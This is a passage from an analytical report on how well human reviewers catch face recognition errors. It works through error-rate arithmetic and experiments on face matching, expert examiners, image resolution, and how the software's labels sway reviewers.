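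Review helps in this example because it removes 800 of the 1,000 false matches, but it also discards 157 of the 475 true ones. Requiring two independent reviewers to agree would discard 262 true matches, and adding a third would leave only 143 true matches and 8 false ones. That loss may be acceptable for an arrest, but an agency trying to identify an injured child would probably rather follow up a few more wrong leads.

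The result also depends on how often the wanted person is in the gallery, which neither the software nor the reviewer controls. If the person were there in only one search in ten, the reviewer would confirm about 64 true matches and the same 200 false ones, so 76 per cent of confirmations would be wrong. A bigger gallery is more likely to include the wanted person, but it also contains more strangers. If doubling the gallery raised the share of searches in which the wanted person is present from 50 to 60 per cent, about half of the confirmed matches would be wrong, up from 39 per cent.

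### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

The second reviewer brings the share of wrong confirmations down to 16 per cent only if they reject four-fifths of the first reviewer's mistakes. The EU's two-person rule depends on second reviewers catching roughly that share, and there are several reasons to expect them to catch fewer.

A second reviewer, even working separately, will tend to repeat the first reviewer's mistakes, because some strangers look more alike than others. Suppose 1,000 false matches include 250 close lookalikes, of which any reviewer accepts 65 per cent, and 750 weaker resemblances, of which any reviewer accepts 5 per cent. Each reviewer then accepts 20 per cent overall. If their errors were independent, both reviewers would accept the same false match about 40 times. In this example they would do so about 108 times, because most of the false matches the first reviewer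 accepts are close lookalikes, which the second is likely to accept as well.

Some evidence suggests that people find the same pairs confusing. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked three separate groups of Londoners to judge 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed two different people. The groups' average ratings of those 16 pairs correlated at 0.88 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Averaging smooths out individual differences, so two individual reviewers would agree less closely, and 16 pairs is a small sample. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the faces themselves.

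People's ratings of the mismatched pairs agreed much less with the software's scores, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 that could have arisen by chance. If that difference is real, a person should be better at catching the software's mistakes than another person's. But Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people and software tended to do poorly on the same pairs. An agency should therefore measure a reviewer's error rate on false matches that the software has actually made, because a rate measured on random pairs of strangers would be far too low.

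The reviewers also usually look at the same picture, so a blur or a shadow can hide a scar from both of them. A second reviewer with a different frame from the footage has a better chance of noticing what the first could not see.

Another problem, made famous by a fingerprint case, is that the second reviewer may know the first one's answer. In March 2004 the FBI's laboratory matched Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a print on a bag of detonators found near the site of the Madrid train bombings. The FBI arrested him in May and held him for 14 days, releasing him after Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, followed up on the resulting changes to how the laboratory checks its work. In a standard verification, the second examiner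 receives the first one's notes and knows the conclusion before starting. After the error, the laboratory added blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the conclusion, for the cases with the greatest risk of error, such as those with a single print.

It is less clear that knowing the answer caused this mistake. According to slides from NIST, the Inspector General found no compelling evidence that the verification procedure had introduced bias. The website Forensic Resources, summarising the Inspector General's original report, points to the enormous size of the FBI's fingerprint database, where a search can return a confusingly similar print. The examiners may simply have been comparing two unusually similar prints. Blind verification stops one examiner from copying another, but it doesn't make the prints easier to tell apart.

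A second reviewer can even make the first one less careful. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation studies in which pairs of people noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In experiments with a chemical plant task, people checked the automation less when they had a partner, and in one of these experiments pairs did not make significantly more checks in total than individuals did. The pairs worked at the same time, whereas reviewers of a match usually work one after the other, so the effect on reviewers may be smaller, but even a modest effect could cancel the benefit of a second review. If having a colleague led each reviewer to accept 45 per cent of false matches instead of 20 per cent, two independent reviewers would confirm about 200 of the 1,000, as many as one careful reviewer working alone.

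In American police work, the second check is often a witness who picks the suspect from a set of photographs, as in Arteaga's case. A lookalike who misled the reviewer can also mislead the witness, so this check may not be independent even though the witness relies on a memory of the crime.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 104 university students. The students learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of other men, then looked for him in a line-up of six pictures. In most line-ups, the researchers replaced him with the most similar face that software found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The other five pictures stayed the same.

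Students picked the innocent lookalike in about 8 per cent of line-ups when he came from either of the smaller galleries and in 20 per cent when he came from the largest. In the largest-gallery line-ups, they chose him 2.4 times as often as the average filler. The students had studied clear photographs rather than witnessed a crime, and some who chose the lookalike might have chosen a filler instead if the fillers had looked more like the culprit. But real galleries are far larger. Police in Michigan searched 49 million photographs in the case of Robert Williams, whom they wrongly arrested. Indiana now bars police from holding a line-up for someone identified by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

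### Rare errors are easier to miss

A reviewer's error rates change with the mix of cases, although the calculations so far treat them as fixed. At a passport desk, nearly everyone is carrying their own passport, so an officer who accepted every traveller would almost always be right. After a long run of true matches, people also tend to need less evidence to judge that a face and a photo match. This habit reduces the total number of mistakes, but those that remain are mostly failures to detect someone using another person's passport, which the officer is there to prevent.

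Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25 per cent of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. In 1,000 comparisons, they would miss about 125 of 500 mismatches in the first case and nearly 50 of 100 in the second. So if better software cut false matches to a fifth, the number that got past the reviewer would fall only to about two-fifths. The better software would still be worth having, but its owner would overestimate the benefit if they assumed reviewers would stay as alert as before.

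Experience does not seem to solve the problem. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) found that security professionals also failed to detect rare fake IDs. Fake IDs are probably much rarer in practice than in experiments. *You shall not pass*, another study of identity checks, offers a guess that under 1 per cent of passengers carry one, and suggests that laboratory results therefore understate the errors at a real checkpoint. A similar problem affects people who monitor other kinds of automation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research in which operators were more likely to stop checking properly when the system was highly reliable.

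In *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, including true matches when those were rare. In a police search, where most of the faces on a candidate list are wrong, a reviewer may therefore become too ready to reject and miss the right person. Rarity does not explain why the 200 false matches get through in the worked example, where two-thirds of the matches are false. It would be a much bigger concern at an automated gate that almost never admitted an impostor.

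### Errors per face, per alert and per arrest

People can correctly describe the same system as almost perfect or mostly wrong, depending on whether they count errors per comparison or per alert. Suppose police use a live camera to check 100,000 faces in a crowd against a watchlist of 10,000 people, which takes a billion comparisons. At a false match rate of one in 100 million comparisons, the software produces about 10 false alerts. It also recognises all five people on the watchlist who walk past. Officers review the 15 alerts, reject eight of the false ones and stop seven people. Two of the seven prove that they are someone else, and the officers arrest the other five.

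| What the errors are divided by | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 faces scanned | 10 false alerts | 0.01% |
| 15 alerts | 10 false alerts | 67% |
| 7 stops | 2 wrong people stopped | 29% |
| 5 arrests | 0 wrong people arrested | 0% |

If nobody on the watchlist had come by, every alert would have been wrong, even though the error rate per face would have been the same. The National Academies quote a 2018 report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch that 95 per cent of British police forces' matches had misidentified people. That is a rate per alert, so a police force could respond with a tiny error rate per face, and both figures could be correct.

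Each figure suits a different purpose. The rate per face roughly indicates a passer-by's chance of being wrongly flagged. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the share of confirmed alerts that are wrong. The rate per arrest is a poor measure of the reviewers because it depends heavily on what investigators do after the match, and a low rate may reflect good detective work. It also leaves out people whom police stopped or questioned by mistake and then let go. To judge the reviewers themselves, an agency needs the share of false matches they accept and the share of true matches they reject.

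### The missing figures

Agencies that use these systems seldom publish the rates needed for this calculation. The National Academies found no comprehensive data on how often American police use face recognition, how often it contributes to arrests or how many of those arrests are wrongful. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the known wrongful arrests, because the total number of searches or arrests is unknown.

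Even a willing agency would find some of the missing rates hard to obtain. When a search finds nobody, the agency usually can't tell whether the software missed the wanted person or the gallery never contained them, so it doesn't know *p*. A software test gives a false match rate for its own photographs, and stills from a shop camera may be much worse. The reviewer's rates vary as well. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) report in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* that the average person errs in 10 to 30 per cent of comparisons between unfamiliar faces, depending on the test, and that people do worse under time pressure and as a session goes on.

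The share of matches that reviewers reject is the figure agencies could publish most easily, but it can mislead. The reviewer in the worked example rejects 65 per cent of the software's matches, which looks like vigorous oversight. A reviewer who rejected 65 per cent at random would have the same rejection rate, but would confirm about 167 true matches and 351 false ones. This means 68 per cent of the confirmations would be wrong, the same share as with no review.

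## Experiments on how well people compare faces

Experiments can measure how many true and false matches reviewers accept, because researchers know who is in every photograph. In the experiments below, people compared faces without knowing the software's answer, so the results reflect their own skill. In practice, knowing that answer can sway a reviewer.

### Why unfamiliar faces are hard

People easily recognise a friend in a blurred photograph or after a haircut, because they have seen that face in many conditions. A reviewer normally compares strangers, and with only one or two pictures of each face, it is hard to tell which differences mean that the pictures show different people and which come from the camera, lighting, expression or a few years of ageing. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that organisations assume staff can review matches without special training because people are good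 at recognising faces in everyday life.

*Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) summarises two standard tests, which show that accuracy drops sharply when photographs become more realistic. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 untrained people judged pairs of clear, front-facing photographs and were right 89.9 per cent of the time. When both photographs showed the same person, they were taken with different cameras in a single session. The Kent Face Matching Test pairs a passport-style photograph with a less controlled one, taken about nine months apart on average. Sixty untrained people were right 66 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers also picked similar-looking strangers for the Kent test, so the gap in time explains only part of the difference.

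People also rely on features that change easily. Argueta and colleagues noticed that when their students sorted photographs of a man they had just studied, some rejected genuine pictures of him because his hair had changed from braids to a buzz cut. This informal observation suggests one way a reviewer could reject a true match, or accept a stranger with a similar hairstyle. People are also worse at telling apart faces from racial groups they have had less contact with, according to research cited in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*.

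People differ widely in how well they compare faces. Carragher and colleagues point out that some are consistently perfect or nearly so, while others barely do better than chance. The average error rate an agency quotes is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the particular officer on duty is.

### Candidate lists from a passport office

Australian passport officers search each applicant's photograph against existing passports to find people who already hold one under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs and commercial software, and was the first published test on realistic candidate lists. For each applicant, the software returned the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked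 face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or say that the list didn't include them.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists with no time limit. They were right on 45 per cent of lists for adults, 41 per cent for adolescents and 39 per cent for children. The children's photographs were about six years apart and the adults' almost ten, but children's faces change faster.

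These scores are worse than they look, because half of the lists did not contain the applicant. A student who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent and caught no fraud. Instead, the students often picked a stranger, both when the applicant was missing and when the applicant was elsewhere on the list.

The second experiment tested whether people who compare faces for a living are better at it. It compared 24 passport officers, who checked candidate lists as one of many duties, with seven specialist facial examiners and 48 untrained people. Everyone had 18 seconds per list. The officers were right 48.1 per cent of the time and the untrained group 47.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Passport staff checked an average of 60 lists a day, and some officers had more than 20 years' experience, but accuracy did not rise with length of service. Officers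 get little feedback from this routine work, since they seldom find out when they have missed a fraud.

The examiners were much more accurate, at 69.1 per cent. They picked the wrong face less often than the other groups but overlooked the applicant just as often, so their advantage was in telling similar people apart, which is the skill a reviewer most needs to stop a false match. But there were only seven examiners, and they were wrong on almost a third of the lists.

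Halving the software's benchmark score is too simple a way to estimate such a system's real accuracy, though White and colleagues conclude that an operator could do this. The participants' scores combine two kinds of error in proportions the researchers chose, and the mix in a working passport office is very different. By one estimate the paper cites, about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, so almost every list there contains only strangers. The reviewer's accuracy would depend almost entirely on how often they reject all eight faces.

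### Examiners and super-recognisers

A small proportion of people, called super-recognisers, are exceptionally good with faces without any training. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave seven of them the same passport test. They scored 76 per cent. White and colleagues' seven examiners had scored 69 per cent, and 47 of the untrained participants had scored 46 per cent. The gap between super-recognisers and examiners was not statistically significant, but with seven people in each group, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

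Super-recognisers and examiners appear to work differently. In another test, they looked at pairs of faces for either 2 or 30 seconds. Super-recognisers were already very accurate after 2 seconds, while examiners did better than students only when given 30. This fits how examiners are supposed to work, comparing faces feature by feature instead of relying on an overall impression. An agency that gives examiners only a few seconds per face probably loses most of the benefit of their skill.

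Towler and colleagues also used a professional test that European forensic laboratories take each year. It has 20 difficult pairs of faces, 13 of the same person and seven of different people, and participants rate each pair on an 11-point scale. The researchers scored the results by "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. A score of 50 per cent is no better than guessing, and 100 per cent means that every same-person pair was rated higher than every different-person pair.

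| Who took the test | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 19 | 97.4% |
| Individual forensic examiners | 16 | 91.0% |
| Super-recognisers | 37 | 88.0% |
| Face recognition algorithms | 10 | 87.6% |
| Police officers and students without experience | 106 | 76.2% |

The laboratories' result shows that human comparison can be very accurate, but the laboratories had two months, their own tools and teams of two to seven people. Individual examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, or about 26 minutes per pair. At that pace, a passport officer who checked only one face from each of a day's 60 lists would need 26 hours. Super-recognisers took about three minutes per pair.

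Super-recognisers and examiners also made different kinds of mistakes. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident judgements that two different people were the same person, while the examiners made no such errors. Examiners answered "inconclusive" about 9 per cent of the time, which super-recognisers hardly ever did. In a police search, this difference in errors matters more than the three-point gap in average scores, because a detective is more likely to act on a confident wrong answer than on a doubtful one. Towler and colleagues suggest using super-recognisers to screen candidate lists quickly and examiners to check whatever they find.

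There is also evidence that people can correctly judge some faces that software gets wrong. One test used by Towler and colleagues consists of 40 pairs of photographs chosen because algorithms had misjudged them. Super-recognisers scored 97 per cent, examiners 90 and students 82. However, the photographs also showed bodies, which gave people information that face recognition software does not use.

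On the seven different-person pairs in the forensic test, people tended to give higher similarity ratings to the pairs that the algorithms rated lower, with an average correlation of −0.19. Mueller and colleagues had found a weak positive relationship on 16 pairs, so the direction remains uncertain. Agreement was low in both cases, and averaging the ratings of people and software generally gave better results than averaging two people's ratings. Combining human and software ratings this way requires the person to rate the pair independently, rather than approve or reject a match the software has already made.

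### False matches from current software

Edakoth and colleagues tested how well 801 untrained volunteers could catch false matches made by current software. They used four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy to compare good-quality, passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people. For each algorithm, they worked out the thresholds that gave false match rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, then sorted the false matches into three bands. Pairs in the loosest band matched at the 1 in 1,000 threshold but not at the 1 in 10,000 threshold, while pairs in the strictest band still matched at the 1 in 100,000 threshold.

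The researchers chose the three different-person pairs that an algorithm had scored highest in each band. They added the three same-person pairs with the lowest scores above all the bands. Each volunteer judged the resulting 12 pairs from one algorithm, in random order and without a time limit, on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person". The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

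| False match rate at which the software would link the pair | False matches that volunteers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 1.70 |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

Volunteers caught about four-fifths of even the hardest false matches, but they recognised only 67 per cent of the true matches. By the formula from the worked example, review multiplies the odds that a match is true by about 8 in the loosest band (0.67/0.085) and by about 3 in the strictest (0.67/0.21).

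The last column of the table shows sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. It measures how well a reviewer can tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs, separately from how readily they give one answer. A reviewer who rejected every pair would accept no false matches, but that would show no skill. Under the theory's assumptions, each pair gives the reviewer an impression of similarity, and these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of pair. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart.

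To calculate it, let *z* be the function that converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0. Then:

d′ = *z*(share of true matches accepted) − *z*(share of false matches accepted)

For the loosest band, d′ is *z*(0.67) − *z*(0.085) = 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81. For the strictest band, it is 0.44 + 0.81, or about 1.25, which matches the published 1.24 apart from rounding. A reviewer with no bias towards either answer would judge about 82 per cent of pairs correctly at a d′ of 1.81, and about 73 per cent at 1.24.

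A second measure, the criterion *c*, shows which answer the volunteers leaned toward. It is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values, and a positive figure means a tendency to say "different". It fell from 0.46 in the loosest band to 0.18 in the strictest, which Edakoth and colleagues describe as reviewers applying a less cautious standard. But the volunteers saw the bands mixed together and did not know which was which. The study also used the same true matches to calculate all three figures, so *c* had to fall once volunteers accepted more false matches. A simpler explanation for the fall is that the faces in the false matches looked more alike in the stricter bands.

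Edakoth and colleagues found that volunteers' detection of false matches fell from about 91.5 per cent to 79 per cent at the strictest setting, so the share they missed more than doubled. The discussion section of the paper incorrectly states that detection rates "dropped by more than half".

The four algorithms also differed in how easily people could spot their false matches. In the strictest band, d′ ranged from 1.06 for the hardest to 1.44 for the easiest, and the share of missed errors varied nearly twofold. An agency choosing between two equally accurate products might sensibly prefer the one whose mistakes are easier to spot, but the evidence for doing so is thin. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs per band, so one unusually close pair of lookalikes could account for much of a difference. About 200 volunteers judged each set, which shows precisely how hard those three pairs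 were but not how hard the algorithm's other false matches would be.

The study used only 39 pairs, which limits all its findings. These were the hardest pairs for the software within each group, so people may accept more than 67 per cent of true matches in ordinary cases. Three-quarters of the pairs each volunteer saw showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". On the other hand, the researchers removed twins, used a small database and could not test settings stricter than 1 in a million, so reviewers of searches in a national gallery would probably miss more. The study also tested single pairs, not candidate lists.

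The US Department of Homeland Security, whose agencies use face recognition on travellers, funded the research. The department has an interest in showing that human review works, and the paper does stress that even untrained people catch most errors. But its main finding is that review becomes less effective as the software's errors become rarer and involve more similar faces, which is not a result that a buyer of the technology would obviously want.

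### Newer software, larger galleries and longer lists

The false matches in the strictest band were harder for people to judge than the pairs in the current version of the Glasgow test, which were selected using both software and human judgement. People had a d′ of 1.24 in that band, compared with 1.64 to 1.75 on the Glasgow test. Better software may therefore make its reviewers' job harder, because it no longer confuses people who look obviously different.

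A 2024 experiment by Clothier, Michalski and colleagues compared how well people reviewed candidate lists from older and newer algorithms. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, reviewers using the newer lists were less likely to pick the right person when that person was on the list, and less likely to reject everyone when that person was missing. The newer lists contained strangers who looked more like the person being sought. White and colleagues' passport test used software that predates modern neural networks, so its error rates may understate how hard a present-day list is to review. Newer systems also find the right person more often, so the harder lists do not make them worse overall.

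The size of the gallery has a similar effect. In Argueta and colleagues' line-up experiment, the closest stranger's similarity score, out of a maximum of 1, averaged 0.18 in the gallery of 500 images and 0.41 in the gallery of about 24,000. A reviewer checking results from a larger gallery would also face closer lookalikes.

White and colleagues may have seen this effect by accident. Their participants were slightly more accurate on applicants who were not white (52 per cent, compared with 48), although research on unfamiliar racial groups would predict the opposite. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more chances to find a close lookalike for a white applicant. White and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

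Longer lists also make the task harder. In one experiment by Heyer and others, cited by Argueta and colleagues, Australian government face examiners searched lists of 10, 50 and 100 images. As the lists got longer, examiners picked the wrong person more often and found the right person less often. Police may use even longer lists. In the search that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Michigan, the reviewer chose the ninth face on a list of 243.

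### Faces a few pixels wide

A face in security camera footage may fill only a small part of the image. Researchers measure its size by the number of pixels between the centres of the eyes. According to guidance from a US forensic science standards body, quoted by Merino and colleagues, face recognition software typically works better when this distance is 64 to 128 pixels.

Merino and colleagues tested people well below that range. They took police mugshots with about 100 pixels between the eyes, shrank one image in each pair to 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5, and enlarged it again so that both faces appeared the same size on screen. One hundred untrained students and university staff each judged 320 pairs, half of them showing the same person, with 15 seconds for each pair. To make the pairs difficult, the researchers chose strangers whom an algorithm scored as similar and pictures of the same person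 that it scored as dissimilar. They also ran that algorithm on the shrunken images.

| Pixels between the eyes | People: same-person pairs right | People: different-person pairs right | Software: all pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 26.6% |

Merino and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance at 10 pixels and below chance at 5. This conclusion needs correcting because participants could answer "unsure", and the study seems to count that as wrong. Someone who admits they cannot tell would therefore score worse than someone who guesses.

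The study's certainty measure can be used to estimate the effect of leaving out "unsure" answers. It gives 1 for a definite answer, a half for "probably" and 0 for "unsure", and it averaged 0.77 at 10 pixels and 0.71 at 5. At most 23 per cent of answers at 10 pixels can therefore have been "unsure", and at most 29 per cent at 5. Without those answers, people were right between 51 and 66 per cent of the time at 10 pixels, which may be somewhat better than chance. At 5 pixels, most people still gave an answer, but they were right no more than about 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

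From 30 pixels down to 10, the algorithm was right at least 95 per cent of the time, while people were right no more than about two-thirds of the time. A person who overruled it on these pairs would usually have made the result worse. But the algorithm made too few mistakes on these pairs to show much about whether people can catch them. At 5 pixels, it wrongly matched about two-thirds of the different-person pairs and people could not reliably correct it, so a reviewer's safest option is to refuse to compare such images.

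Experts also compare faces less accurately when the images are poor. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier study by Norell and others that tested 17 forensic examiners on stills from surveillance footage. The examiners were right on 94 to 99 per cent of the best images but only 45 to 54 per cent of the worst.

### Training and selecting reviewers

The EU AI Act requires training for reviewers, but face comparison has proved rather hard to improve through training. White and colleagues noted in 2015 that nobody had tested whether the professional guidelines for training worked, and that some of the recommended methods did not improve accuracy. The effect of training appears to depend on what is taught. Edakoth and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Towler and others in which novices became more accurate when told to concentrate on particular facial features.

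Feedback may also help. In research that White and colleagues cite, people improved when they learned whether each answer was right, and groups did better than individuals. But *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* describes a study by Dowsett and colleagues in which a pair did no better than its stronger member, or did worse than two people with independent errors should have done.

The best evidence that training could work is that forensic examiners repeatedly outperform untrained people. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on pairs of faces in which one was masked, and both groups did better than the controls. Scientists at NIST think that examiners' training may teach them to use additional cues. But none of these comparisons can separate the effect of training from that of selection, because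 people who are good at comparing faces may be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job. To find out whether training helps, an agency would have to train randomly chosen staff and compare them with colleagues it had not yet trained.

There is a stronger case for selecting reviewers by ability. Accuracy among the Australian passport staff ranged from 20 to 85 per cent on the same task, and such differences tend to persist from one test to the next. White and colleagues therefore propose choosing reviewers by their scores on a simulation of the job, which would cost little. An agency could start by moving its weakest performers to other duties. Finding the very best reviewers takes more effort. Towler and colleagues screened 1,600 people to recruit 24 of their super-recognisers, who had to score far above average on three tests.

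A selection test should also distinguish skill at telling faces apart from a tendency to say "same" too readily. Someone who finds nearly every true match may do so partly because of that tendency, as super-recognisers tend to. A police force might want such a person to look for a missing child but not to make the final decision before an arrest. Reporting d′ and the criterion separately would reveal the tendency, which a single percentage could hide.

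### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these experiments used much better pictures than a police reviewer gets. White and colleagues used passport photographs, and the volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study saw evenly lit faces looking straight at the camera. Merino and colleagues reduced the resolution but kept the pose and lighting of a mugshot. A still from a shop camera can be small, dark, tilted and partly covered by a cap all at once, and adding up the separate effects of these problems doesn't give their combined effect. However, a real reviewer may have several frames to choose from, or see the person's build and gait on film.

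Laboratory tests also differ from real work in their timing. An 18-second limit may be short for an examiner, who would normally have special tools and no fixed limit, but long for an officer with a queue at the desk. Participants finish within an hour or so, whereas passport and border staff compare faces every working day.

Mistakes in these experiments also have no legal consequences. Knowing that an error could ruin someone's life might make a reviewer more careful, and Towler and colleagues suggest this as one reason why examiners avoid confident misidentifications. But a serious crime also creates pressure to name somebody. In their study, super-recognisers who worked for the police were more inclined to say "same person" than those recruited from the public, so working where errors have consequences does not in itself make people cautious.

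White and colleagues suggest avoiding some of these limits by mixing lists with known answers into the ordinary workload. Staff would then judge them at their usual speed, with their usual images, believing the outcome was real.

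## Experiments on how the machine's answer sways the reviewer

Reviewers usually know the software's answer when they compare two faces. In a police search the software has already proposed the match, and at many checkpoints its decision is on the screen. Researchers test the effect of that knowledge by showing people the same faces with different answers. Because they assign the answers at random, a consistent difference in people's judgments must come from the answer.

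### Labels attached at random

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin of a Maryland laboratory that tests biometric systems, has the simplest design. The researchers gave 376 paid volunteers a booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of them showing the same person. One group compared the faces without help. A second group was told that a computer had already judged each pair, and its supposed decision was printed beside the faces: "same person" on green or "different people" on orange. A third group saw the same labels but believed that a person had made the decisions. In these two groups, each pair was labeled "same" for half of the volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels were right only half the time.

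Volunteers accepted 25 per cent of the pairs that showed different people when the label was "same", and 17 per cent when it was "different". The group without labels accepted 19 per cent. Volunteers also accepted more of the true matches with a "same" label (72 per cent) than with a "different" one (66 per cent). The average rating moved by 0.39 of a point on the seven-point certainty scale. The paper's abstract describes the shift as a full step along the scale, but that was true only near the middle, where a label could change "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person".

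The labels swayed volunteers equally whether they thought the source was a computer or a person, even though more of them distrusted other people's identifications (18 per cent) than a computer's (8 per cent). A colleague's answer may therefore sway a second reviewer about as much as the software's would.

Labels apparently had this effect by reducing the evidence people needed to agree with them, while people saw the faces about as well as before. The criterion, which measures how readily people answer "different", clearly differed, at 0.05 with "same" labels and 0.27 with "different" labels. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart, was 1.24 with "same" labels, 1.38 with "different" labels and 1.39 without any, and these differences were within the margin of error. Sensitivity would have fallen if the labels had distracted people from the faces,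 as Fysh and Bindemann had suggested after an earlier experiment. If the labels work by changing the criterion, telling reviewers to look harder may not help much. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that people in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment followed the labels even after instructions to ignore them.

Reviewers of search results see only pairs that the software has linked, so the "same" label is the relevant one. On these figures, a reviewer's confirmation multiplies the odds that a match is true by about 3.7 without a label (0.70/0.19) and by about 2.9 with a "same" label (0.72/0.25). In the earlier worked example, with 475 true matches and 1,000 false ones, the share of confirmations that are wrong would rise from 36 to 42 per cent. The loss is modest, and its size is uncertain because the margins of error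 around 19 and 25 per cent overlap slightly.

### Masks and warnings about accuracy

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), at the same laboratory, then made the faces harder to compare in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. They reused the labelled pairs and, for some participants, covered the lower half of one face in each pair with a digital mask. In a second experiment, all the labelled pairs had masks, and the researchers told participants that the algorithm was right either 65 or 95 per cent of the time, although its answers were still right only half the time.

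| Condition | People | Different-person pairs accepted with a "same" label | Different-person pairs accepted with a "different" label | Shift in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, no masks | 223 | 25% | 17% | 0.22 |
| 2022, no masks | 51 | 21% | 16% | 0.21 |
| 2022, masks | 50 | 33% | 13% | 0.45 |
| 2022, masks, "65% accurate" | 162 | 29% | 24% | 0.16 |
| 2022, masks, "95% accurate" | 172 | 32% | 21% | 0.25 |

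Masks more than doubled the labels' influence on the criterion. They also cut accuracy from about 80 per cent to between 63 and 70 per cent, but participants were just as confident. Their ratings averaged 1.88 points from "not sure" both with and without masks. People may therefore not notice that they are relying more on the software, and asking reviewers how certain they are would not reveal it. A cap or a blurred still also removes information, so police reviewers may rely most on the software when the picture is poor, which is when the software is least reliable.

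Stating the algorithm's accuracy reduced the shift in criterion to 0.16 or 0.25. Barragan and colleagues conclude that awareness of errors reduces bias, and they recommend training to raise it. Their table seems less encouraging, because people shown a "same" label still accepted 29 to 32 per cent of the different-person pairs, against 33 per cent without the accuracy figure. Most of the improvement came from people following "different" labels less. A warning of this kind might help someone who checks the software's rejections at a passport gate, but it would probably prevent few mistakes by someone who sees only proposed matches. The comparison is also between two experiments with different participants, so it is weaker evidence than comparisons between the random labels within each experiment.

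### Person and software together

Labels that are wrong half the time help isolate a cause, but they are unlike any system an agency would buy. Carragher and colleagues simulated a more realistic system, which was right on 95 per cent of pairs. They based its answers on a real algorithm but added errors on the pairs that the algorithm had found closest. Their 160 online participants, who knew how accurate the system was, judged 40 pairs alone and then 40 more with the system's answer beside each pair.

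People were right 82.2 per cent of the time alone and 91.3 per cent with the software's help. The software alone would have scored 95 per cent, with one false match and one missed match in the 40 pairs. Going by the published averages, a typical participant corrected 1.1 of those two errors but overturned about 2.6 of the software's 38 correct answers.

People were therefore more accurate with the software than without it, but less accurate than the software alone. This result is encouraging for an agency that adds software to help its existing staff, but worrying for one that adds staff to check its software. The staff can be partly defended, because overall accuracy counts a rejected true match and an accepted false match as equally bad, while a police force may be willing to lose some true matches to avoid a wrongful arrest. The published averages do not separate the two kinds of error.

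Reviewers can also score high on overall accuracy without providing any oversight. Eight participants accepted every answer the software gave and scored exactly 95 per cent, which was better than the average participant, but they would never have caught a false match.

Trust had a similar double effect. The 130 participants who trusted the system at the outset gained more from it than the 30 who did not, but were also more easily misled. Without the system's answer, both groups were right about 78 per cent of the time on the pairs it got wrong. When they saw the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 53 per cent among those who trusted the system and 67 per cent among those who didn't. This comparison was exploratory and rests on two system errors per person. Still, it suggests that reviewers need to know when to disagree with the system, and that trusting it more or less is not enough. Participants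 judged this poorly, since their confidence in their own ability did not predict their accuracy.

### Scores and criminal records on candidate lists

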